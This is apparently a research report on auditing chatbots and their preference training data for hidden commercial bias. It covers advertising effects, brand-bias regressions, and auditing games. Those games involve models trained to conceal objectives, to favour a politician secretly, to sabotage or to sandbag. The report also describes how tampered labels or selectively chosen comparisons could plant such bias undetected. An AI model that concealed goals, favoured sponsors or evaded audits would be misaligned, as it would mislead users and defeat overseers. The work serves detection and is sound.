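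When ChatGPT's public site and its API were asked the same question, on average only 12.0% of the websites cited by either were cited by both. For Gemini the figure was 14.8%. The researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna through the API because the public site identified itself as that model, but they could not confirm this, so the site and the API may differ in the model, the search or both. Either way, an auditor who tests only the API could clear a product that consumers never use.

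ChatGPT used phrases of personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. The audit did not compare advertisers with other companies. It also can't serve as a pre-advertising baseline, because the researchers collected the answers from Dutch addresses in early September, shortly after advertising reached the Netherlands.

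### A before-and-after test for a live service

An auditor could test whether advertising changes ChatGPT's answers by recording them before and after companies start advertising there. The auditor would first choose a group of companies that are about to start and match each with a similar company that isn't, based on product, price and how often ChatGPT already names it. The auditor would then write a fixed set of questions that mention no brand, such as which running shoes to buy for under $100, and submit them many times on the public website, always from the same place and with a fresh history. The auditor would save each full answer with the date and any information about the model version.

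Some of the accounts should show ads and some should not. Suppose the share of answers that name an average company in each group changes as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers, accounts with ads | 20% | 29% | +9 |
| Non-advertisers, accounts with ads | 20% | 22% | +2 |
| Advertisers, ad-free accounts | 20% | 25% | +5 |
| Non-advertisers, ad-free accounts | 20% | 22% | +2 |

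The non-advertisers' 2-point change would probably have happened anyway, for instance because a new model names more brands. Subtracting it leaves advertisers with an advantage of 9 − 2 = 7 points in accounts with ads and 5 − 2 = 3 points in ad-free accounts. The four-point difference suggests that part of the advantage arises while ChatGPT answers, perhaps because ad text reaches the model.

A trained bias would appear at the other three points. If the same model serves accounts with and without ads, whatever it learned in training affects both, and an auditor who only compared the two would miss it. But finding a bias there would not prove that OpenAI trained on ad data. A company that starts to advertise in ChatGPT has probably increased its marketing elsewhere too, and ChatGPT may have found the resulting reviews through web search.

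Ad-free accounts can differ from accounts with ads in other ways that affect a comparison. Users on the free plan can switch ads off, but OpenAI then gives them fewer messages and withholds some tools, such as deep research. Paying users may get different models. Temporary chats in a new account look like the better control, because OpenAI shows no ads in them and ordinary chats in a new account have little stored history to draw on.

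An auditor could also be misled by counting how often an ad names the same company as the answer above it. The ad system reads the conversation, so an answer that recommends hiking boots can lead it to show an ad for boots. The answer would then be influencing the ad, which OpenAI openly says happens. The auditor should therefore sort companies by whether they advertise at all, and ignore which ad appeared under which answer.

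The auditor needs roughly 6,750 independent answers for each of the eight percentages in the table to have an 80% chance of detecting the example's four-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. One answer can count for several companies, which reduces the number of answers to collect. But answers to the same question resemble each other, and so do one company's results from week to week, so adding companies helps more than repeating questions.

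A better version would randomise which companies advertise, so the auditor wouldn't need to match them. The auditor could recruit small companies that don't advertise yet, pay for campaigns for a randomly chosen half, and switch those campaigns on and off in random weeks. If ads influence ChatGPT while it answers, mentions of a company should rise and fall with its campaign. An effect of training would more likely appear with a new model and persist after the campaign stopped. However, OpenAI has little to gain from favouring companies with small budgets, so an auditor would still have to monitor large advertisers, whose campaigns outsiders can't randomise.

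### Why a null result would not clear the training data

If the auditor finds no advantage for advertisers, that would be evidence against a large, direct effect on the answers tested, and OpenAI could fairly cite it. It would be much weaker evidence that the preference data and guidelines are free of commercial bias.

The comparison would miss any bias that helps all sellers equally. A developer that rewarded clicks on ads might teach its chatbot to recommend buying new shoes when the old ones only need new laces. Such answers would create more occasions for ads, but they would increase mentions of advertisers and non-advertisers equally. An auditor could track how often ChatGPT recommends a purchase, but would have no unaffected group of companies for comparison. The design also can't detect a bias that the model had before the first measurement, because it would affect the first and later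 measurements alike.

Commercial influence may enter a conversation before the recommendation, through the questions a model asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, ran a small simulation in which one model asked a shopper a question and another, which did not know the sponsor, recommended one of two products. When the first model asked a neutral question, the second recommended the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. The figure stayed at 40% when the researcher told the first model that the platform would profit from a sale but instructed it to remain helpful. It rose to 70% when the researcher told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's strong point and leave out the rival's. An AI judge checked 20 of those recommendations and found all of them consistent with what the shopper had said.

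Li's shoppers were simulated and the harmful instruction was blatant, so the result shows only that the method can work. It matters because ChatGPT asked the user a question in 82% of the product recommendations that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected. A test that stops at the first answer would not show where those questions lead. The auditor should at least record the questions and check whether they repeatedly ask about features on which advertisers do well.

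Preference data can be biased without visibly affecting the current model. OpenAI might have collected labels that favor sponsors and not yet used them, or other reward signals might have outweighed them. OpenAI could weight the same labels differently when training the next version of ChatGPT, and the auditor would then have to test its outputs again.

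## Auditing preference datasets that are public

Tests of a chatbot's answers can't rule out bias in the preference data used to train it, and developers rarely let outsiders read that data. But a few preference datasets are public, and researchers have developed several ways to find out what their labels favour. This work shows how much a data audit could establish if auditors had full access.

Much of this work uses the same three datasets. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworkers compared two answers and picked the more helpful one. When they were testing for harm, they picked the more harmful one, which then counts as the rejected answer. The Arena comparisons come from LMArena, a website where visitors talk to two anonymous models at once and vote for the better one (Findeis, 2026, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*). PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 1,396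 people and 21 models, mostly about values and controversial topics.

Commercial bias is unlikely to turn up in any of the three datasets. Arena's voters don't follow a company's annotation guidelines, and the versions that researchers analysed predate advertising in ChatGPT. The datasets are more useful for testing whether the methods would work on a company's own data.

### Working back from labels to rules

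In Constitutional AI, a model turns written principles into labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, go in the opposite direction and look for a short list of rules that would reproduce existing labels. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads one labelled comparison at a time and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
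2. A program groups rules with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to the comparisons and records which answer the rule favours, or that the rule is irrelevant.
5. The program drops rules that don't help to predict the labels, along with rules that are relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by how many more labels they get right than wrong.

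The researchers first tried this on 30 comparisons that they had labelled using three arbitrary rules, one of which was to prefer lemon ice cream to raspberry. The recovered rules were often close to the originals, and a model that followed them reproduced the labels better than one without them. A preference for lemon ice cream is similar to a preference for a brand, so the method can find an arbitrary taste for a product, at least when a third of the comparisons are about it.

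Tests on real data mostly found preferences about style. The researchers generated 400 rules from 1,000 Arena and PRISM comparisons, selected those that looked like biases, and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons. Where the length rule applied, the overly long answer won 57% of the time in Arena and 58% in PRISM. Where the neutrality rule applied, the answer that put neutrality ahead of information won 58% of the time in PRISM but only 41% in Arena. A later toolkit, *Feedback Forensics* (2025), compares datasets on traits of style, tone and character. Bold and italics were relevant to 60% of general Arena comparisons but only 2% of PRISM's, so PRISM contains almost no evidence about whether people like that formatting.

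Findeis and colleagues report no rule about a brand or sponsor in their main results, but their method would probably have missed one. If one comparison in 500 named a certain brand in only one of its answers, a sample of 1,000 comparisons would contain about two of these. Any rule the model proposed from them would fall far below the 10% threshold.

An auditor could get around this by removing the threshold and giving the method only comparisons that mention the brand. The researchers did something similar with sets of 30 and 80 comparisons when they tried to explain why some PRISM participants favoured or disliked a particular model. The sets were too small to leave any comparisons for testing the rules. The researchers also warn that a rule can match the labels without being the annotators' reason, and that several different lists of rules may match equally well.

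### Finding features that nobody specified

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for differences between paired answers before they look at the preference labels. They turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its content and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which it is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model checks that description on up to 300 other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

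| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking questions | +7 points | 24% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 20% |
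| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion | +11 points | 4% |

The features predict the labels fairly well, achieving on average 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. In another dataset, Community Alignment, some annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

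Movva and colleagues also show that the preferences a dataset can reveal depend on how its answers were generated, since labels can reveal a preference only where the two answers differ. Sampling answers at random, the standard approach, mostly produces differences in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment instead uses sets of four answers from one model that was asked for diverse values, and these differ more in substance, such as luxury versus budget recommendations.

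That contrast is the closest they come to commerce, and none of the features they single out concerns a brand or sponsor. This is weak evidence that the data contain no such preference, because a rare brand is unlikely to get its own feature when there are only 32 for the whole dataset. Even the abortion feature, the narrowest in the table, covers 20 times as many pairs as a brand that distinguishes one pair in 500.

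An auditor can still use the first half of the method, which needs no labels, to count the pairs in which only one answer names the brand. If there are hardly any, the model can't have learned much about the brand from the labels.

*Value Imprint* (2024), an earlier audit, classified the content of RLHF datasets by the human values it expressed. The most common were information seeking and wisdom or knowledge, while prosocial and pro-democratic values were underrepresented. Its method can be used to examine a dataset before training on it. But its published conclusions concern broad values, and recommendations of Nike and Adidas would presumably both count as information.

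Finding a bias in the data can also make it easier to repair. Movva and colleagues relabelled Arena comparisons in which voters had favoured harmful answers over refusals, which raised a model's score on a safety test by 37% without reducing its general performance. Relabelling might also remove a brand preference, but it would help less in a case like the one in *Alignment Tampering*, where the branded answers were better and an honest annotator would choose them again.

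### Tracing a preference to particular records

An auditor who finds that a reward model favours a brand will want to know which labels taught it to. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model for every record:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(record)

L is the reward model's error on a comparison. ∇L(record) describes how the error on one training record changes as the model's weights change, and ∇L(test) describes the same for a test comparison. H describes how sharply the total training error rises as the weights move away from their current values. The result estimates how much the error on the test comparison would grow if the training record counted slightly more. A negative number means the record helps the model get the test comparison "right".

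A commercial audit would use test comparisons between equally good answers, with the branded one marked as the winner. The training records with the most negative influence would be those that contributed most to the model's preference for the brand. Adding up the influence scores by annotator, vendor or delivery date could show whether those records came from one source, which would be useful if someone at a vendor had altered labels for a client.

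*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions can detect complex labeller biases in preference datasets and can help non-experts label more like experts. Its conclusions don't mention brands. The method gives only approximate results for large neural networks, because nobody can compute the Hessian (H) exactly for them. Auditors can trace a bias to a person or vendor only if the records show who made each label, and public datasets often lack this information.

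A different approach is to build a reward model that an auditor can read. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, calculate the score as a weighted sum of features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

Each z is the strength of a feature in the answer, and each w is the weight that preference training gave it. The larger version has about 65,000 features. It learned them from general web text, not from the preference data, so a brand that is rare in the comparisons might still have a feature whose weight the auditor could read directly. The examples Zhang and colleagues describe concern topics such as programming and ethics, and it is not yet known whether individual brands have clean features. The auditor would also examine a new reward model trained on the developer's data, not the one the developer used.

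### A regression test for one brand

These methods mostly search for whatever stands out. An auditor who already suspects a particular brand can ask a narrower question by adapting the regression that Movva and colleagues used:

P(A chosen) = σ(α · Δquality + β · Δbrand)

Δquality is how much better answer A is than answer B on some measure of quality. Δbrand is 1 if only A names the brand, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both or neither do. α is the weight of quality in the labels. The auditor wants to know β, the bonus an answer gets for naming the brand when quality is equal.

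Suppose that 1,000 pairs name the brand in only one answer, and that the branded answer is better in 800 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, the better answer always leads by one unit of quality. The table uses invented figures to show how often the branded answer might win if the labels were fair and if they were biased.

| | Pairs | Branded answer wins, fair labels | Branded answer wins, biased labels |
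|---|---|---|---|
| Branded answer is better | 800 | 80% | 85% |
| Plain answer is better | 200 | 20% | 30% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 68% | 74% |

With the fair labels, the better answer wins 80% of the time whether or not it names the brand, so β is 0. The branded answer wins 68% of all pairs only because it is usually better. With the biased labels, the formula gives two equations:

α + β = ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73

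−α + β = ln(0.30/0.70) ≈ −0.85

Adding them and dividing by two gives β ≈ 0.44, so the branded answer would win about 61% of the time against an unbranded answer of equal quality. An auditor who looked only at the totals would suspect both datasets.

### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a brand that wins 55% of equal-quality pairs, which corresponds to a β of 0.2. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed is

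n = ((1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.05 is the difference between 55% and 50%. Only pairs in which exactly one answer names the brand count. If one pair in 500 qualifies, the auditor needs about 390,000 pairs in total.

The rate of one in 500 is an assumption, and the true rate will differ between brands and datasets. At that rate, a public dataset can easily be too small. The Arena dataset that Findeis and colleagues used has about 33,000 comparisons, which would provide about 66 qualifying pairs. With that many, the auditor could reliably detect a preference for a brand only if the brand won at least about 67% of them.

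The estimate of 780 qualifying pairs is a best case because it assumes that the two answers in each pair are equally good. When one answer is clearly better, quality mostly decides which answer wins, so the pair provides less information about the brand's effect. If the better answer wins 80% of the time, as in the example with fair labels, the auditor needs about 1,220 qualifying pairs, or 610,000 comparisons.

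Auditors therefore need targeted pairs instead of a random sample. If the full dataset is large enough, they can search it for every comparison that mentions the brand. Otherwise they can write their own pairs, for example two equally good answers to a question about running shoes, each recommending a different brand. They could then hire annotators to label 780 such pairs. At Lambert's estimate of between one dollar and just over ten per human preference, this would cost roughly $800 to $8,000, which most auditors can afford.

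New labels show what annotators would choose now, but not whether someone tampered with the developer's existing labels. To test the existing labels, the auditor could train a reward model on them and use it to score the new pairs. If the model consistently scored one brand higher, that would suggest it had learned the preference from the data, provided that the same base model showed no such preference when trained without the comparisons that mention the brand.

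The new annotators should also get the original guidelines and training. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found that training people, and in some settings just rewording the question, changed the preferences they expressed, although the task's underlying rewards stayed the same. Participants compared a vehicle's routes in a simple game, so the effect may differ in size for chatbot answers. But an auditor who asked new annotators a different question couldn't tell whether a change in β came from the question or from the original labels.

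### Choosing a measure of quality

A poor measure of quality can do more damage than a small sample. If the auditor's measure picked the wrong answer as better in one pair out of five in the example with fair labels, the regression would give a β of almost 0.6, which is larger than the 0.44 from the biased labels. The branded answers usually are better, so the regression attributes to the brand whatever quality the measure misses, and more data would only make the auditor more confident of the wrong result.

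No measure of answer quality is perfect. A reward model trained on the same labels would be the worst choice, because it would have learned any brand bonus and would count it as quality, hiding the bias. Length, the only factor Movva and colleagues adjusted for, is too crude. They also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, partly because the numbers they used to represent each answer are unlikely to capture whether it is correct. But product advice often depends on objective facts, such as whether a shoe costs less than $100.

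An AI judge from another company could check those facts, but it may have brand preferences of its own. The auditor could replace brand names with neutral labels, which works for judging clarity and completeness but not for judging whether the recommended shoe is any good. It would be better for the auditor to have product experts rate a few hundred pairs, check the AI judge against their ratings, and report β under several measures. If β stays positive under all of them, imperfect measurement is a less likely explanation.

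The auditor also has to separate a taste for a brand from a taste for specific advice. In HH-RLHF, answers that gave direct advice did better than ones that asked clarifying questions, and an answer that names a shoe is more direct than one that discusses cushioning in general. Annotators might therefore favour Nike, Adidas and every other brand equally. Adding another term to the regression deals with this:

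P(A chosen) = σ(α · Δquality + γ · Δproduct + β · Δpartner)

Δproduct records whether only one answer names any product, and Δpartner records whether only one names a commercial partner's product. γ then measures the general advantage of being specific, and β measures any extra advantage for partners. Pairs in which one answer recommends a partner's product and the other a comparable rival's are especially useful, because both answers are specific.

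### Deciding which brands to test

This version of the test requires a list of commercial partners, which public datasets don't include. Press releases reveal some partnerships, but advertisers, resellers and a vendor's other clients may be known only to the companies involved. The partnership dates also matter, because a label from 2024 can't reflect an advertising contract signed in 2026 unless the parties were already negotiating. An auditor without the list could test well-known companies but might miss a paying partner.

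If an auditor tests 200 brands separately at the 5% level, about ten will appear to have an advantage or disadvantage by chance, even if the data is fair. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the requirement from 780 to about 2,000 qualifying pairs for each brand. A more efficient approach is to list all known partners before looking at the labels, test them together, and examine individual companies only if the combined result is positive. However, averaging across partners could hide a strong preference for one of them.

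Keyword searches can also miscount company mentions. A search for "Shell" or "Apple" will find seashells and fruit, and one for "Alphabet" will miss YouTube. A correct match may also be unfavourable, as when an answer names Tesla only to warn about a recall. A language model can sort most of these cases, but someone should check a sample by hand. Unfavourable mentions should be coded separately, because a preference for answers that criticise a rival could also be commercially useful.

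### When the labels are not stable preferences

All these calculations assume that a label records what the annotator thought of the answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that people often contradict themselves. When the same person in PRISM rated nearly identical exchanges more than once on a 100-point scale, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

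Choosing which annotators to trust can change the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset of human ratings of how harmful prompts are, removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful on average, so the inconsistency was not just noise that would average out. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons between clearly better and worse answers are probably more stable than these harm ratings. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

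The brand test relies on close comparisons, where people are least likely to have a firm view. If 30% of the labels were random, a brand that would otherwise win 55% of the time would win only 53.5%, and the auditor would need about 1,600 qualifying pairs instead of 780. People without a firm view may also pick the name they recognise, which would favour large brands even if nobody had paid for it. The auditor should decide in advance how to treat inconsistent annotators, and report β with and without them, so that a company can't choose whichever filter makes the bias disappear.

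How a developer combines several annotators' votes also matters. Coyne points out that the developer can use either the majority's choice or the share of votes for each answer. If five annotators each independently have a 55% chance of choosing the branded answer, the majority will choose it 59% of the time. Training on majority choices would raise the brand's bonus from 0.20 to about 0.38. The auditor should therefore ask for the individual votes, which also show whether one group of annotators is responsible for the result.

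Working conditions could also bias the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress or long exposure to distressing material might change what annotators prefer. This is a hypothesis, because most of the evidence about strain comes from content moderators and little comes from people who compare chatbot answers. In one of the paper's illustrations, 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, so the overall win rate shifts by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. If annotators under strain favored familiar brand names, which nobody seems to have tested, a shift of that size would be more than half of the five points the auditor is trying to detect.

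Timestamps could help distinguish fatigue from a commercial instruction. If the preference for a brand grows over each working session and disappears after a break, fatigue is the more likely cause. If it appears among all annotators on the same day, the auditor should ask whether the guidelines changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose similar checks for label changes around updates to guidelines or vendor policies. Public datasets often include timestamps but seldom record workloads or breaks.

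Annotators who share a vendor, a trainer and a schedule may also make the same mistakes, which reduces the amount of independent evidence. With one label per annotator, the required sample grows by the factor

D = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of annotators in each group, and ρ is how similar the labels within a group are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). With groups of 40 and a ρ of only 0.05, D is 2.95, and the auditor needs about 2,300 qualifying pairs instead of 780. Researchers have not measured ρ for RLHF annotators, so an auditor would have to estimate it from the data, which again requires knowing who labelled each pair.

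### What reading the data can miss

An auditor can learn little about a commercial chatbot from even a thorough test of a public dataset unless the chatbot's developer trained on that dataset. An auditor who receives a company's private data needs proof that the company trained on it. The tests described here can also miss a bias, because they all look for something that a person or a program can recognise in the text, such as a brand name, a style or a value. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that training data that looks clean can still pass on a trait to the model trained on it.

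## A blind test of what auditors find with and without the training data

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the researchers know the fault, they can measure how much reading the training data helps the auditors. Many later games build on one that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

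### The planted objective

Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, whether or not users would like the result, and to conceal this aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from Meta's Llama 3.3 in three stages:

1. The model learned from invented documents about reward models, which described 52 odd tastes that a fictitious Oxford study had supposedly found. Reward models liked chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, for example, and answers that ended by recommending a film.
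2. The researchers sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them by how many of the tastes they satisfied, and used DPO to train the model towards the high-scoring ones. They held five of the tastes back from this stage. (Marks and colleagues had used imitation and reinforcement learning here.)
3. Further preference pairs taught the model to hide its aim when someone questioned it.

The finished model's answers also matched the five biases that no preference pair had rewarded, so it had apparently learned the general aim of satisfying such biases and not just a set of specific habits. An auditor who saw only its answers might have attributed the chocolate in them to a deal with a confectioner, though nobody stood to gain from it.

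### What four teams can show

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the original model found the objective, but its summary does not break the result down by access. Even if the three successful teams had the model's internals and training data and the fourth could only send prompts, the result could be due to chance. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. Auditors also vary in skill, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out, and nobody can repeat the same audit blind after learning the answer.

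The training data in this game was unusually revealing because the invented documents described each taste explicitly. The preference pairs alone would have shown that answers with chocolate or film recommendations were repeatedly preferred, but not why, and they contained nothing about the five tastes held back. So even if teams with the data did clearly better, that would be a stronger argument for giving auditors all the training data than for giving them only the preference data.

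The data's contribution is also hard to separate from that of interpretability tools. These tools examine a model's internal activity, often with a sparse autoencoder that splits it into readable features. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues note that Marks and colleagues' autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents. An auditor with the model's weights but not its training data could not have built that autoencoder.

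The replication used a public autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. One of its features still became active both when the model catered to one of the tastes and when the model read the documents, so auditors may be able to find a clue in the weights alone. But the researchers knew the objective when they searched, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), about models that deliberately underperform on tests, warns against treating such after-the-fact successes as evidence that auditors could detect a problem without knowing what to look for.

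Prompting techniques did poorly on both versions. One technique has the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, and it revealed something about the tastes in 1.2% of samples from the original model. Another has the model complete a sentence about why "the assistant" behaves strangely, and it did so in 11.4% of samples. On the replicated model, both rates fell to nearly zero after the concealment training.

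Anthropic later had an AI agent play the same game. *When AI Snitches*, a summary of that work by the software company Maxim AI, reports that the agent succeeded 10% to 13% of the time in a single run and 42% of the time when it pooled the findings of many runs. Its success depended on having interpretability tools or semantic search, which finds text by its meaning. The summary does not separate the contribution of each, so how much the training data helps remains an open question.

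### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench replaces the single model with 56. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, using different training methods, and trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

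| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written prompts that make the model write as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

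The best tools needed no access to the model's internals, although some needed more control over the text than a public chatbot allows. Tools that used the internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse, partly because it wasted effort on false leads.

The way the researchers planted a behaviour affected the agent's success as much as the tools did. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing their own behaviour, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations. A vendor who altered labels would be supplying examples rather than descriptions, so an auditor should probably expect the harder case.

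Two of the planted behaviours resemble commercial bias. One set of models promoted themselves when summarising information, and the agent reliably noticed this through ordinary chat. Another set gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. When it could make the models write as the user, it discovered the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of them, because they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. A chatbot that praised a sponsor in every answer about shoes would be like the first case, while one that did so only for customers of a certain shop would be more like the second.

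None of the 13 tool sets in AuditBench included the training data, so its results can't show what the data would add. AuditBench also had no clean models, so it did not penalize an agent for suspecting every model.

### A hidden loyalty, with the data open

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested both the models and the data. They trained models of three sizes to favour one politician, which is close in form to favouring a sponsor. The models encouraged users to act on extreme views when doing so would help the politician, and otherwise behaved normally. They showed this loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% when the researchers substituted another politician.

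Fixed sets of prompts did not detect the loyalty in any of the models when the auditor did not know whom it served, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions worked in 7% to 17% of attempts on the main models. This suggests that a list of a company's commercial partners could help an auditor more than many extra prompts.

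Lamerton and Roger then diluted the harmful conversations with ordinary ones and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random records from each mixture by how concerning they were.

| Share of harmful records | Records with the top rating | Of these, truly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The researchers conclude that reading the data is a good first line of defence, since one correct flag is enough to start an investigation. However, Haiku raised two false alarms each time, or about 2% of the innocent records, and found perhaps a third to a half of the harmful ones. These rates come from tiny numbers, but if they held and one record in 1,000 were harmful, an auditor would face about 50 false alarms for every real find. The harmful records also encouraged political violence, which is much easier to spot than a preference for a response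 that recommends the wrong running shoe.

Some training data shows a reader almost no sign of how it will change a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. One dataset of everyday questions and answers made the model apologise repeatedly when criticised. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and chose each one's side effect from a list of eight. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing, which was that high because many datasets had several of the listed effects. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%, though much of that came from repeatedly choosing one very common effect. When only the effect each dataset was built to produce counted as correct, the researchers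 scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

These datasets contain example answers rather than preference pairs, but Ye and colleagues cite a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) that works on preference data. It keeps only the comparisons that push a model towards some trait, such as a liking for a certain animal, even if none of them mentions the animal. The sources don't report anyone testing this with a brand, but if it worked, a vendor could bias a chatbot by choosing which honest labels to deliver. A regression on brand names would miss this bias if none of the comparisons named the brand, so the auditor would have to ask for the comparisons that the vendor left out.

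### Counting false alarms

An audit is useful only if it also clears models that lack the bias it tests for. When automated auditors knew both the politician and the condition, the version of Lamerton and Roger's smallest model without loyalty training looked loyal in 70% of audits, while the version trained to be loyal did in only 40%. Comparing the real politician with other names gave a fairer test. In the full-knowledge setting, fixed prompts drew loyal answers from the medium-sized model in 18% of attempts for the real politician and 4% to 8% for four others.

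*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic game with five models, three of which sabotaged the company's work and two of which did not. A human auditor with about 2,100 automatically generated conversations per game setting classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but averaging them with thousands of others hid them. Averaging could also hide a sponsor preference confined to a few products, so someone should read the individual answers that score worst.

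The saboteurs did not try to hide, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used ten models and one team of auditors, and its researchers likewise say they can't estimate how often their methods would succeed.

### A matching test for commercial bias

A test for commercial bias could combine the strengths of these games. Researchers would start with one open model and one preference dataset and produce many versions of five kinds. For each biased version, they would draw the sponsor at random from ten comparable brands, so that auditors could not mistake a preference the model already had for a planted one.

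| What the researchers do | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Change labels so that the sponsor's answers win | Biased through preference data, deliberately |
| Leave the labels alone but keep only pairs that push towards the sponsor | Biased through preference data, deliberately |
| Supply better-written answers that name the sponsor, and label honestly | Biased through preference data, with no one favouring the brand |
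| Train on documents that praise the sponsor, then use fair preference data | Biased, but not through preference data |
| Use fair data throughout | Not biased |

Before the game, the researchers would check on separate prompts that each biased version names its sponsor more often than the clean ones do. Otherwise they might blame an auditor for missing a bias that isn't there. They would also write annotation guidelines for every version, and add a clause favouring the sponsor to the guidelines for some of the versions with changed labels. Only the versions with this clause would contain written evidence of intention, so the researchers could see whether auditors claim to have found intention in the others.

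The test would randomly assign auditors to one of four kinds of access: chat alone, chat and weights, chat and preference data with its guidelines, or all of these. This would separate the effect of having the data from the effect of having the weights. Auditors with the weights could also try the method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which exposes hidden behaviours by training a small part of the model a little further and doesn't require knowing what triggers them. Half the auditors in each group would also get the list of ten brands, to measure how much knowing the possible sponsors helps.

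Auditors must not be able to infer the answer from the files' size, format or dates. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) took similar precautions, checking that flawed and clean models answered every call in the same form. It also logged each call by the AI auditor and looked for attempts to inspect the model instead of querying it.

Each auditor would give one verdict per model, not ten guesses. Suppose the results came out as follows (the figures are invented):

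| Access | Biased models flagged | Clean models flagged | Correct flags if 1 model in 10 is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without preference data | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| With preference data | 80% | 30% | 23% |

The last column for auditors with the data is 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%. These auditors would find more of the biased models, but their accusations would be less reliable. This could easily happen, because a large dataset contains many brands and some will win unusually often by chance.

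The researchers would need about 39 audits of biased models and 62 of clean ones in each row, or 202 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting each difference at the usual 5% significance level. The chance of detecting both would then be about 64%. At two hours each, the audits would take about 400 hours, which is feasible. They should cover many separately trained models, since repeated audits of one model are not independent. Comparing the kinds of planted bias with one another would require more audits.

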